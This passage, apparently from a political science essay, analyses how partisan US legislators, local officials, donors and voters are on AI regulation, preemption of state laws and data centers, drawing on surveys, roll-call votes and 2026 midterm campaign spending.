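| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI that predicts crime for police outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% | .65 |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% | .64 |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | .54 |
| Risks of automating work outweigh benefits | 30% | 18% | .32 |
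| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | .20 |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | .15 |
| Risks of personalized recommendations outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% | .10 |
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% | −.07 |

The gammas for policing and weapons are close to the .68 that Converse found between party and opinions on employment or housing among congressional candidates in 1958. Answers on self-driving cars were unrelated to party. Gamma tends to be higher when a question has only two possible answers, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the comparison with Converse's figure. The parties had argued about police and defense for decades before anyone asked about AI, but neither had a position on self-driving cars.

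Legislators also agreed more on whether to act than on how. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. But 53 percent of Republicans wanted government to oversee AI without formally regulating it, and another 8 percent preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's expertise in AI.

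Jacobson and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out how the answers fitted together. This method finds the weighted combination of answers that accounts for the most variation among respondents, then another, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. They applied it to twelve items, including party, for the 91 legislators who had answered them all. The main component accounted for 53.9 percent of the variation. It ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and support for regulation, and was only weakly related to party. A separate component, accounting for 21 percent, combined being a Republican with wanting to listen to the public.

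This suggests that legislators hold beliefs about AI that are tightly constrained but largely separate from party. One component accounts for 53.9 percent of the variation, which would require a correlation of about .50 between items if every pair were equally correlated. Among Coppock and Green's political insiders, the average correlation between questions about the same subject was only .39. However, several of the legislators' questions were close to rewordings of one another, so anyone would tend to answer them consistently. These included whether regulation was necessary or would stifle innovation, whether it was too soon to regulate, and whether ethical risks mattered more than innovation. The 29-point party gap on formal regulation also amounts to a correlation (phi) of only about .27, so the weak role of party is less surprising than that gap might suggest.

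### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

The same division between fears and remedies appears in a larger survey. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Party made a clear difference on only two of 17 questions about what AI would do to their communities and the country. Republicans were slightly less hopeful than Democrats about AI's effects on physical health and quality of life. Large majorities expected more surveillance and misinformation.

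Party mattered for nearly every policy. The next table gives the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans on a five-point scale of agreement, after adjusting for age, education, the local vote and other characteristics. Hatz and colleagues coded independents as one step from each party, so each gap is twice their published coefficient.

| Policy | Democrats' greater support, in points |
|---|---|
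| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.3 |
| Wage subsidies where wages fall | 1.3 |
| Stronger social safety net | 1.1 |
| Checking hiring systems for bias | 0.8 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.7 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| Retraining for people who lose their jobs | 0.6 |
| Subsidies for making chips and AI hardware | 0.5 |
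| Stricter data privacy rules | No clear difference |

The four largest gaps concern taxes and welfare, on which the officials would probably have disagreed even if nobody had mentioned AI. More than half said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. But a Republican county commissioner can reject a basic income without knowing anything about how AI will affect employment, because, in Converse's terms, it is enough to know which positions go together without knowing why.

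Local officials' support for AI regulation in general grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. Among Republicans it rose from 43 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, and among Democrats from 75 to 84 percent. The party gap fell from 32 points to 16, but Hatz and colleagues interviewed different people each year and found no statistically significant narrowing in their main model. On this broad question, national polls of the public found a gap of about 16 points in the autumn of 2026.

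Both surveys came before President Trump's second term, the fight over state AI laws and the backlash against data centers, so they are evidence of earlier opinion. Local officials also have little say over frontier models, and 57 percent of them thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

### How an AI bill becomes partisan

Besides their survey, Jacobson and colleagues studied AI laws in three states and identified four triggers that lead legislators to fall back on party positions. The first is how supporters define the problem. Legislators of both parties worried about secrecy, but a bill about racial bias revived an existing party argument. The second is the policy tool, since Republicans accepted a duty to notify people more readily than a duty to collect data or meet a standard. The third is the choice of witnesses. Republican legislators gave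 much more weight than Democrats to private companies, while both parties were equally willing to hear academics on AI's ethical effects. The fourth is the policy "subsystem" to which people attach the bill, an established area such as criminal justice or insurance with its own committees, lobbyists and familiar arguments.

Because AI touches many policy areas, supporters of an AI bill have some choice about which area to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", and an Idaho bill from 2019 is an example. Courts were starting to use software to estimate whether a defendant could safely be released before trial. The bill, sponsored by the Republican Greg Chaney, originally required proof that such software was free of bias. Opponents on the committee denied that the software was biased, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys argued that the real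 injustice was cash bail, which the software might help to replace. In this form, the bill was part of an old dispute over race and criminal justice.

Chaney and his allies stopped stressing bias and argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The testimony interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it now seemed to be about government hiding behind machines. Chaney dropped the requirement to prove that the software was fair and kept the requirement to open its records to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The bill had only narrowly left committee, but the legislature passed it unanimously.

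Business interests as well as principle brought the coalition together. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail. Republicans who usually listen to industry cast an unusual vote for regulation because an industry was asking for it.

Colorado legislators split along party lines on one law about algorithms but not on another. In 2021 the legislature considered a bill against discrimination by the algorithms that insurers use. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill that restricted facial recognition in policing and schools, and only two witnesses opposed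 it. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

Jacobson and colleagues attribute the contrast largely to the way supporters combined education with policing and to the different witnesses. A simpler explanation is that Republicans were applying their ideology. The Colorado facial recognition law and the Idaho law both restricted government, while the insurance law put duties on private business, so a conservative who distrusts government can consistently support the first two and oppose the third. Four laws in three states are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers chose only bills that passed, which excluded any that party conflict had killed.

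Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of state AI laws by Srinivas Parinandi and others, which found that legislators' party and ideology played a growing role in roll-call votes, with a partisan divide on consumer protection. Unemployment and inflation seemed to explain whether a state adopted AI laws, but control by one party did not.

### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws has drawn policymakers into the argument over AI more directly than any other question. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The near-unanimous vote did not mean that the parties agreed or that the idea was dead.

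Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the Senate effort for a moratorium on state AI laws, voted to remove the moratorium once a compromise had collapsed and he was certain to lose. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November. Trump's December order against state AI laws pursued the same goal without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a privacy group that has contested every federal move toward preemption since then.

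The administration has been more willing to accept voluntary rules. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. This resembles the oversight without formal regulation that most Republican state legislators preferred in 2021 and 2022. By September he was arguing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

Some members of Congress have tried to trade preemption of state AI laws for binding national rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that three Republicans and three Democrats released in June. Its main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of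 AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use them. It would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost developers up to $1 million a day.

Two safety groups refused this offer, although safety advocates had some reason to take it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. According to Tech Times'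 *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

Support for preemption therefore leans Republican, with exceptions on both sides. Three House Democrats signed on to a version of it, while some Republican governors who are skeptical of AI want to keep their own states' laws. Preemption also brings each party's principles into conflict. Republicans have to choose between fewer rules for business and states' rights. Democrats usually favor national standards, but the frontier safety laws that the draft would have replaced came from California, New York and Illinois, which all have Democratic legislatures.

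Members of Congress have rarely had to vote on safety rules for the models themselves. In July a bipartisan group introduced a separate House bill that took provisions for audits and transparency reports from the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Two months later, St. George (2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*) expected no vote on AI regulation soon. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to advance an AI safety bill around the end of September, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection put Republican opposition on record, but it doesn't show how many Republicans shared it.

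### One data center bill and two results

The House vote on data centers shows how little one can learn from a single roll call. The Ratepayer Protection Act, led by a Colorado Republican and a Florida Democrat, would require state utility regulators to consider making data centers pay part of the cost of new generating capacity. The House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026 (Santaliz, 2026, *House votes to curb AI data center costs*). Trump was defending data centers at the time and had warned that communities that rejected them would be "backwards and poor".

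The next day the Ohio Republican Jon Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected. On September 30 the Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance it, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Only four Democratic senators voted in favor (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center energy*).

| Vote | Result | How the parties divided |
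|---|---|---|
| Senate removes moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | 99–1 | One Republican against |
| House passes Ratepayer Protection Act, September 2026 | 417–3 | Nearly all of both parties in favor |
| Senate fails to advance the same act, September 2026 | 57–43 | Four Democrats joined the Republicans |
| Senate advances a broader energy bill, November 2026 | 73–25 | Democrats split |

In the House vote, the correlation between party and position (phi) was at most about .09, because hardly anyone voted no. In the Senate, it was .92 if all 53 Republicans voted to advance the bill, as the totals suggest. Democrats' views on electricity prices had not changed in the two weeks between the votes. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that they said the bill did not go far enough. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection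 bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) points to the same weakness, since the bill required regulators to consider the rules but not to adopt them.

The Democrats also had an election to consider. Husted was running against the former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, and data centers were the main issue in the race. *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes an analysis by Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, that said Democrats could either look bad by blocking a popular bill or hand Husted a victory. Democrats denied that politics had anything to do with their votes and, as National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reports, dismissed the bill as little more than political messaging. Senators who wanted tougher rules and senators who wanted to help Brown both had reason to vote no, so the roll call doesn't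 show which motive a senator had.

After the election the Senate took up a much broader bill, which would speed up federal permits for energy projects and make data center developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need. It voted 73 to 25 to move ahead. At least 21 of the 25 opponents were Democrats, according to the list in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). A senator could support the data center rule and still object to faster permits, so these opponents did not necessarily want households to pay instead, despite what the headline suggests. Since there were only 53 Republicans, at least 20 of the votes in favor came from Democrats or independents allied with them. The bill later passed the Senate by 62 to 33 (Bommarito Consulting, *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33*, 2026).

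### Why votes can exaggerate constraint or hide division

Party discipline makes legislators' opinions look more closely connected than they are. Suppose the Senate held two party-line votes like the one on September 30, on unrelated AI bills. If party correlated at .92 with each vote, and nothing else connected the votes, they would still correlate with each other at about .85 (.92 × .92). A researcher might conclude that senators had a coherent theory of AI when they had only voted with their party.

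Leaders also choose which questions reach the floor. Republican leaders in the House did not commit to a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act until shortly before the midterm elections, when members wanted to show that they were doing something. If three of ten possible AI bills divide the parties from each other and the other seven split each party internally, and leaders schedule only the three, the voting record will show a party conflict over AI even though most of the bills cut across party lines.

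Bundling AI provisions into larger bills distorts the record further. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the 2025 budget bill and later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium on state AI laws and would have voted no if she had. Observers could infer her loyalty on the budget from that vote, but they would have been wrong to infer that she supported the moratorium.

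Lopsided votes can hide disagreement, because legislators can cast the same vote for incompatible reasons. In 2019 Illinois legislators of both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Mary Flowers, a Democratic representative, worried that notification might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use the technology. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Some Republicans may have liked a light rule because it made the practice respectable and held off stronger rules, while some Democrats saw it as a first step toward them. In 2021 a small group of Republicans voted against a stronger rule requiring some employers to report the race of applicants and hires.

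The Senate's vote on the moratorium probably concealed similar differences. Some senators wanted to protect state AI laws permanently, some wanted a national law before overriding the states, and some did not want to be on the losing side. NOMINATE, the standard method of placing members of Congress on a left-right scale from their votes, normally leaves out any roll call in which the minority is smaller than 2.5 percent. It would therefore not use either the 99–1 vote or the 417–3 vote to measure ideology.

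Sponsorship has some advantages over roll calls, because members decide for themselves whether to put their names to a bill. Jacobson and colleagues list thirteen federal bills on AI and related subjects that had support from both parties. But sponsors often look for a partner from the other party so that they can call a bill bipartisan. Three Democrats backed the Great American AI Act, so some Democrats would accept preemption, but their colleagues' reaction showed that the three were not typical of the party.

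### Which questions follow party

American policymakers' views on AI follow party most closely on new versions of older questions. These include taxes and income support for displaced workers, binding rules for business, and police and military use of AI. Privacy and transparency divided the parties much less, as did AI's expected effects on society, even among officials who disagreed strongly about how to address those effects.

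These results partly support Converse. Politicians connected a new subject to their existing beliefs, as he expected, and on policing and weapons the link with party was about as strong as any he found among candidates in 1958. But they did so question by question. Among the state legislators, the main division over AI was between enthusiasm and caution, and it was largely unrelated to party. A legislator's party helped predict her opinion of autonomous weapons, but not whether she thought AI's ethical risks were serious.

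Preemption and data centers are less settled. Republican leaders have pushed for preemption, and most organized opposition to the June draft came from the Democratic side, but enough members of each party disagree with their own party to make compromise possible. On data centers, both parties want to be seen protecting households from higher utility bills, so their recorded disagreements have been over how strict a rule should be, what else the legislation contains and who gets the credit.

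The evidence is weakest on catastrophic risk. Neither survey asked politicians whether AI could escape human control, and members of Congress have put little on the record about it beyond a few bills and statements. The six backers of the Great American AI Act were evenly split by party, but a Republican objection stopped Warner's bill. An anonymous survey of members and their staff could ask about loss of control, chip exports and mandatory testing together, and would show whether answers on one issue predict answers on the others after accounting for party.

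## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Roll-call votes are weak evidence of what politicians think of AI, because party leaders decide what comes to a vote. Wealthy donors have more freedom, since they can fund a campaign about AI alone and choose which politicians it helps. If elites divided over AI along left-right lines, accelerationists would finance one party and safety advocates the other. The November 2026 results can help show whether voters are divided in the same way as donors.

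### Who paid, and for whom

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. They report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but they can take money from nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, so the filings don't always show where the money originally came from.

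Leading the Future, a political network that began in August 2025, supports light AI regulation and a national law overriding state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The four gave about 93 percent of the $80.8 million that the network's committees raised. The network told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but that figure includes nonprofits, so it can't be confirmed from the filings.

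Safety advocates founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm claimed to have raised $80 million by June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), and Gage puts Anthropic's share at $40 million by the election. However, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The nonprofit still supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Public First's Democratic committee had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, that $15.4 million came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify. Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly by paying for the nonprofit's other work.

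Public First's named donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million in the second quarter (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Some OpenAI employees were therefore funding the opposite side from their company's president.

The populist committees are smaller. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors. A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. These committees mainly attack candidates, and Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

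| Network | Campaign spending | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $37.6 million | $10.6 million for, $8.2 million against | $18.8 million for |
| Public First | $26.4 million | $18.5 million by its Democratic committee | $7.9 million by its Republican committee |
| Populist committees | At least $5.2 million spent or announced by mid-October | One general-election target | Nine general-election targets |

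The first row comes from Citation Needed, and the second combines two Transformer sources, its tracker and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The populist sums come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), and the targets come from Gage.

Leading the Future is ahead in the table, but the table leaves out anything the populist committees spent after mid-October. Gage, using figures from November 6, gives Leading the Future only $27.9 million and all the safety and populist committees together $44.4 million, so on her count the opponents of light regulation spent more. None of these sums was large for the election. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) cites a total of $79 million for AI committees, about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on congressional races according to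 Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

### Why two networks paid for both parties

Leading the Future and Public First each set up one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future devoted 64 percent of its spending in support of candidates to Republicans. About 70 percent of Public First's spending went through its Democratic committee, but a single New York primary accounts for most of that. If all the money Public First spent on that primary came from its Democratic committee, it spent more on Republicans than on Democrats elsewhere.

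This is roughly what one would expect if elites' beliefs about AI formed a narrow belief system, in which strong views on AI don't determine party choice. Each network could also find allies in both parties. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

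But donors can also support both parties for tactical reasons. A company that wants allies in Congress needs them whichever party wins, and safety advocates need votes from both parties to pass a law. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a pro-cryptocurrency political network that rewards sympathetic politicians of either party. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. An accelerationist choosing candidates by their beliefs would probably not have supported him.

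Party can still matter to the donors if the tactical explanation is right. Hashim and Irwin report that the Democratic donor Ron Conway regretted giving money to Leading the Future, and they blame the network for courting donors from both parties and then alienating them with partisan moves. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI staff. A shared view of AI regulation brought these donors together, but it wasn't enough to keep all of them.

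The populist committees, by contrast, spent almost entirely against Republicans. But right populists had no committee of their own, according to Gage, so the spending records cover only one side of the populist camp and can't show that populism about AI is confined to the left.

### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him and nothing against any other candidate. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which would leave about $13 million from Public First. That total was 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries.

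Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, but the result was a poor test of whether Democratic voters wanted AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Nobody can tell from one election whether Bores lost because of the attacks, in spite of the support, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

The advertising may have mattered more to other politicians than to New Yorkers. A legislator elsewhere could conclude that writing an AI law will bring an $8 million campaign against her, or that it will bring even more money in her defense. One observer pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. The same report describes Doug Fiefia, a Republican who won his race for the Utah state senate after resisting White House pressure to drop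 an AI transparency bill.

### Whether voters rejected accelerationists

Several commentators saw the November results as a verdict on the industry. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, wrote that voters had fought back against "tech oligarchs". Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the June draft on federal preemption, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails.

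The populists' record seems to support this reading. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's in the general election. But both lists include the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the "11 for 11" record covers ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

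A better test is to compare candidates of the same party who were backed by different networks. If voters were rejecting accelerationists, Public First's Republicans should have done much better than Leading the Future's. The table covers the two networks' 13 general-election candidates whose results Gage reports by name. It omits Leading the Future's winners in safe seats, whom Gage does not name.

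| Supported by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing that every Democrat won and every Republican lost would be right for 12 of the 13 candidates. Guesses based only on which network supported each candidate would be right for at most 8, one more than guessing that everyone lost. The most direct comparison is Florida's 25th district, where Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First.

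Thirteen candidates are too few to rule out a modest effect of AI money, and neither network chose its candidates at random. But a large national backlash against accelerationists should have shown up in this comparison, and party explains nearly all of the difference in results.

Newsweek's analysis of defeated incumbents has a similar problem. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI boosters, but didn't give the share among those who survived. If about 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, roughly 13 of the 15 would likely be boosters even if their position on AI had no effect on the results.

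Voters also had few chances to reject Leading the Future's candidates. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) explains how backing favorites inflates a network's record. Fairshake could advertise a success rate of about 92 percent because it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's victories in safe seats are equally weak evidence that voters approved of its views.

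It spent more supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than any other general-election candidate. Press reports put the sum at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed's later count is $5.2 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andrews used the nickname to turn the donation against Graham, so the money may have lost Graham votes. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, and Andrews' advertisements tied Graham to Trump and the cost of living as well as to data centers.

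### The votes on data centers

Local ballot measures are better evidence of opinion on the industry because voters could vote on data centers without choosing a party. Of 41 measures in ten states, 40 went against the industry. (Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 39.) Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies that want tax breaks (Merchant 2026, in *A generative election*).

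Residents usually put a measure on the ballot where a project has already caused anger, so the 40 out of 41 result overstates opposition in a typical town. In exit polls, large majorities still opposed a data center in their own community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)).

Opposition to a data center is a poor measure of concern about AI risk. Reason magazine reports that voters worry most about higher electricity prices. In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers that its sponsors presented as protection for air, drinking water, public health and utility rates (Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). A resident could vote for it without having an opinion on whether AI might escape human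 control. The bans also don't distinguish between the camps of tech leaders, since Anthropic needs data centers as much as its less cautious rivals do.

In the CBS exit polls, most voters who opposed data centers supported Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This suggests that party was the more central attitude, in Converse's sense, for these Republicans. They kept their opposition to data centers but voted with their party even when its record conflicted with that view. A ballot measure let them act on their opposition without abandoning their party.

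### What the exit polls measure

In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 3 percent named AI as the country's most important problem.

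These results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter can call all of prices, corruption, health care and data centers "major" factors, but she can name only one most important issue. The exit poll also grouped AI with data centers, so it can't distinguish a voter worried about her electricity bill from one worried about extinction.

Neither question measures how many people would have voted differently if AI had never come up. A loyal Democrat who dislikes data centers can truthfully call them a major factor even though she would have voted Democratic anyway. If 56 percent of voters call AI a major factor and it changes the choice of one in fifty of them, it changes about 1 percent of all votes. That is enough to decide a few close races but far too little to produce a landslide.

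Campaign professionals disagreed about whether advertising against data centers moved votes. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on it, according to Newsweek, considerably more than all the AI committees spent. Hashim and colleagues take such spending as a sign that campaigns thought the subject moved votes. A Trump-backed committee attacked Democrats for their own links to data centers, and one Montana advertisement featured a safety researcher warning of human extinction. But just before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

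Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, leaving Democrats less able to stand out. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been quicker to campaign on the issue, in which case they would have done worse with any message. Comparing candidates can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that showed the advertisements to a random half of the voters in a district could.

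AI may have decided some individual races. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) presents a surprise Democratic victory in New Jersey's 2nd district as a likely case. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. That conclusion fits the evidence better than the claim that voters nationwide voted against accelerationists, because the results closely followed party.

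### When public agreement affects policy

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, helps explain why Congress could leave AI largely unregulated although about two-thirds of the public wanted more regulation. In a hypothetical district with 100 voters, 66 want more regulation and 12 want less. If none of them chooses a candidate based on this issue, a legislator loses no votes by blocking a bill, but a well-funded committee may spend millions against her if she supports it. Organized donors can therefore determine the policy even though most of her voters disagree with them.

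The calculation changes if a few people vote on AI alone. Suppose three of the hundred do, and they divide in the same proportion as everyone else. By blocking the bill, the legislator then loses about two and a half votes and gains half a vote. She can ignore that loss in a safe seat but not in a close one. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, made the same argument before the election, saying that politics depends on intense voters even if they are few. Hashim and colleagues compare these voters to the small groups who vote on guns or abortion.

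The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political spending, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that industry money drowns out ordinary Americans. It counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. That total includes both Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future, who funded opposing campaigns. When rich donors disagree, legislators are freer to follow their voters, but they also depend on one group of donors for protection from another. Even the money on the public's side came largely from people who work in the industry or from anonymous donors.

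The 2026 elections changed the politics of data centers. Voters made policy directly in dozens of places, and candidates of both parties found it useful to criticize the industry. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states important to the industry. Governors and local councils now have reason to worry more about voters than about developers.

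The change is less certain for rules on frontier models. Industry money became less intimidating, since Leading the Future lost its most prominent race and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that includes mandatory testing, partly because members will be less afraid of the industry. But such a law wouldn't by itself show that AI safety had become salient to voters, because Democrats won their large majorities mainly for other reasons, and a majority can pass a law that few voters asked about.

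Voters' low interest in the details also makes it easier for organized groups to shape AI bills. Few people will know whether a bill requires outside testing or only a company report, or how far it overrides state laws. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to divide over such choices because the party won with many kinds of candidates and little consensus on AI. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million to spend and says it is preparing for 2028.

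## Whether party leaders' positions are spreading to the public

A new issue usually becomes partisan when voters learn where their party's leaders stand and adopt the same position. Jacobson and colleagues note that AI policy had few established party cues in its early years, which helped bills win support from both parties. President Trump's orders, the fight over state laws and a midterm campaign have since provided some cues. Yet most Republicans thought in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast, so they had either not heard about Trump's opposition to a slowdown or rejected it.

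### How a leader's position reaches a voter

John Zaller's 1992 model of public opinion separates these possibilities. Zaller assumed that most people have no fixed opinion when a pollster asks a question, and that they form an answer on the spot from whatever reasons, or "considerations," come to mind.

People first have to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it. Those who follow politics receive many more. People then accept or reject each message they receive. They tend to reject those that conflict with their values or loyalties, but only if they can see the conflict, which often depends on a second kind of message, a cue about who is on which side. A Republican who missed the cue may accept an argument for licensing AI models that a better-informed Republican would recognize as a Democratic one and reject. When a pollster calls, people sample from the considerations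 they have accepted and give an answer that roughly averages them. Recent considerations come to mind most easily, so a question that mentions China can get a different answer from one that doesn't.

Paying attention to politics makes people more likely to receive a message from the other party but less likely to accept it. Suppose Republicans with low, medium and high attention have a 20, 50 and 90 percent chance of receiving a Democratic argument for regulating AI, and those who receive it have a 90, 60 and 10 percent chance of accepting it. The argument then persuades 18, 30 and 9 percent of the three groups, so it has the most effect on Republicans with medium attention.

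The model also implies that a party whose leaders disagree will have trouble passing on a position. For example, attentive voters might hear four reasons from Democratic leaders and four from Republican leaders, and accept all four from their own party and one from the other. Inattentive voters hear a few of the same reasons and reject none, because they don't know which party's leaders gave them. A voter's chance of supporting regulation is the share of her accepted reasons that favor it.

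| Leaders' positions | Attentive Democrats in favor | Attentive Republicans in favor | Inattentive voters in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Democrats for regulation, all Republicans against | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All Democrats for regulation, Republicans evenly split | 90% | 60% | 75% |

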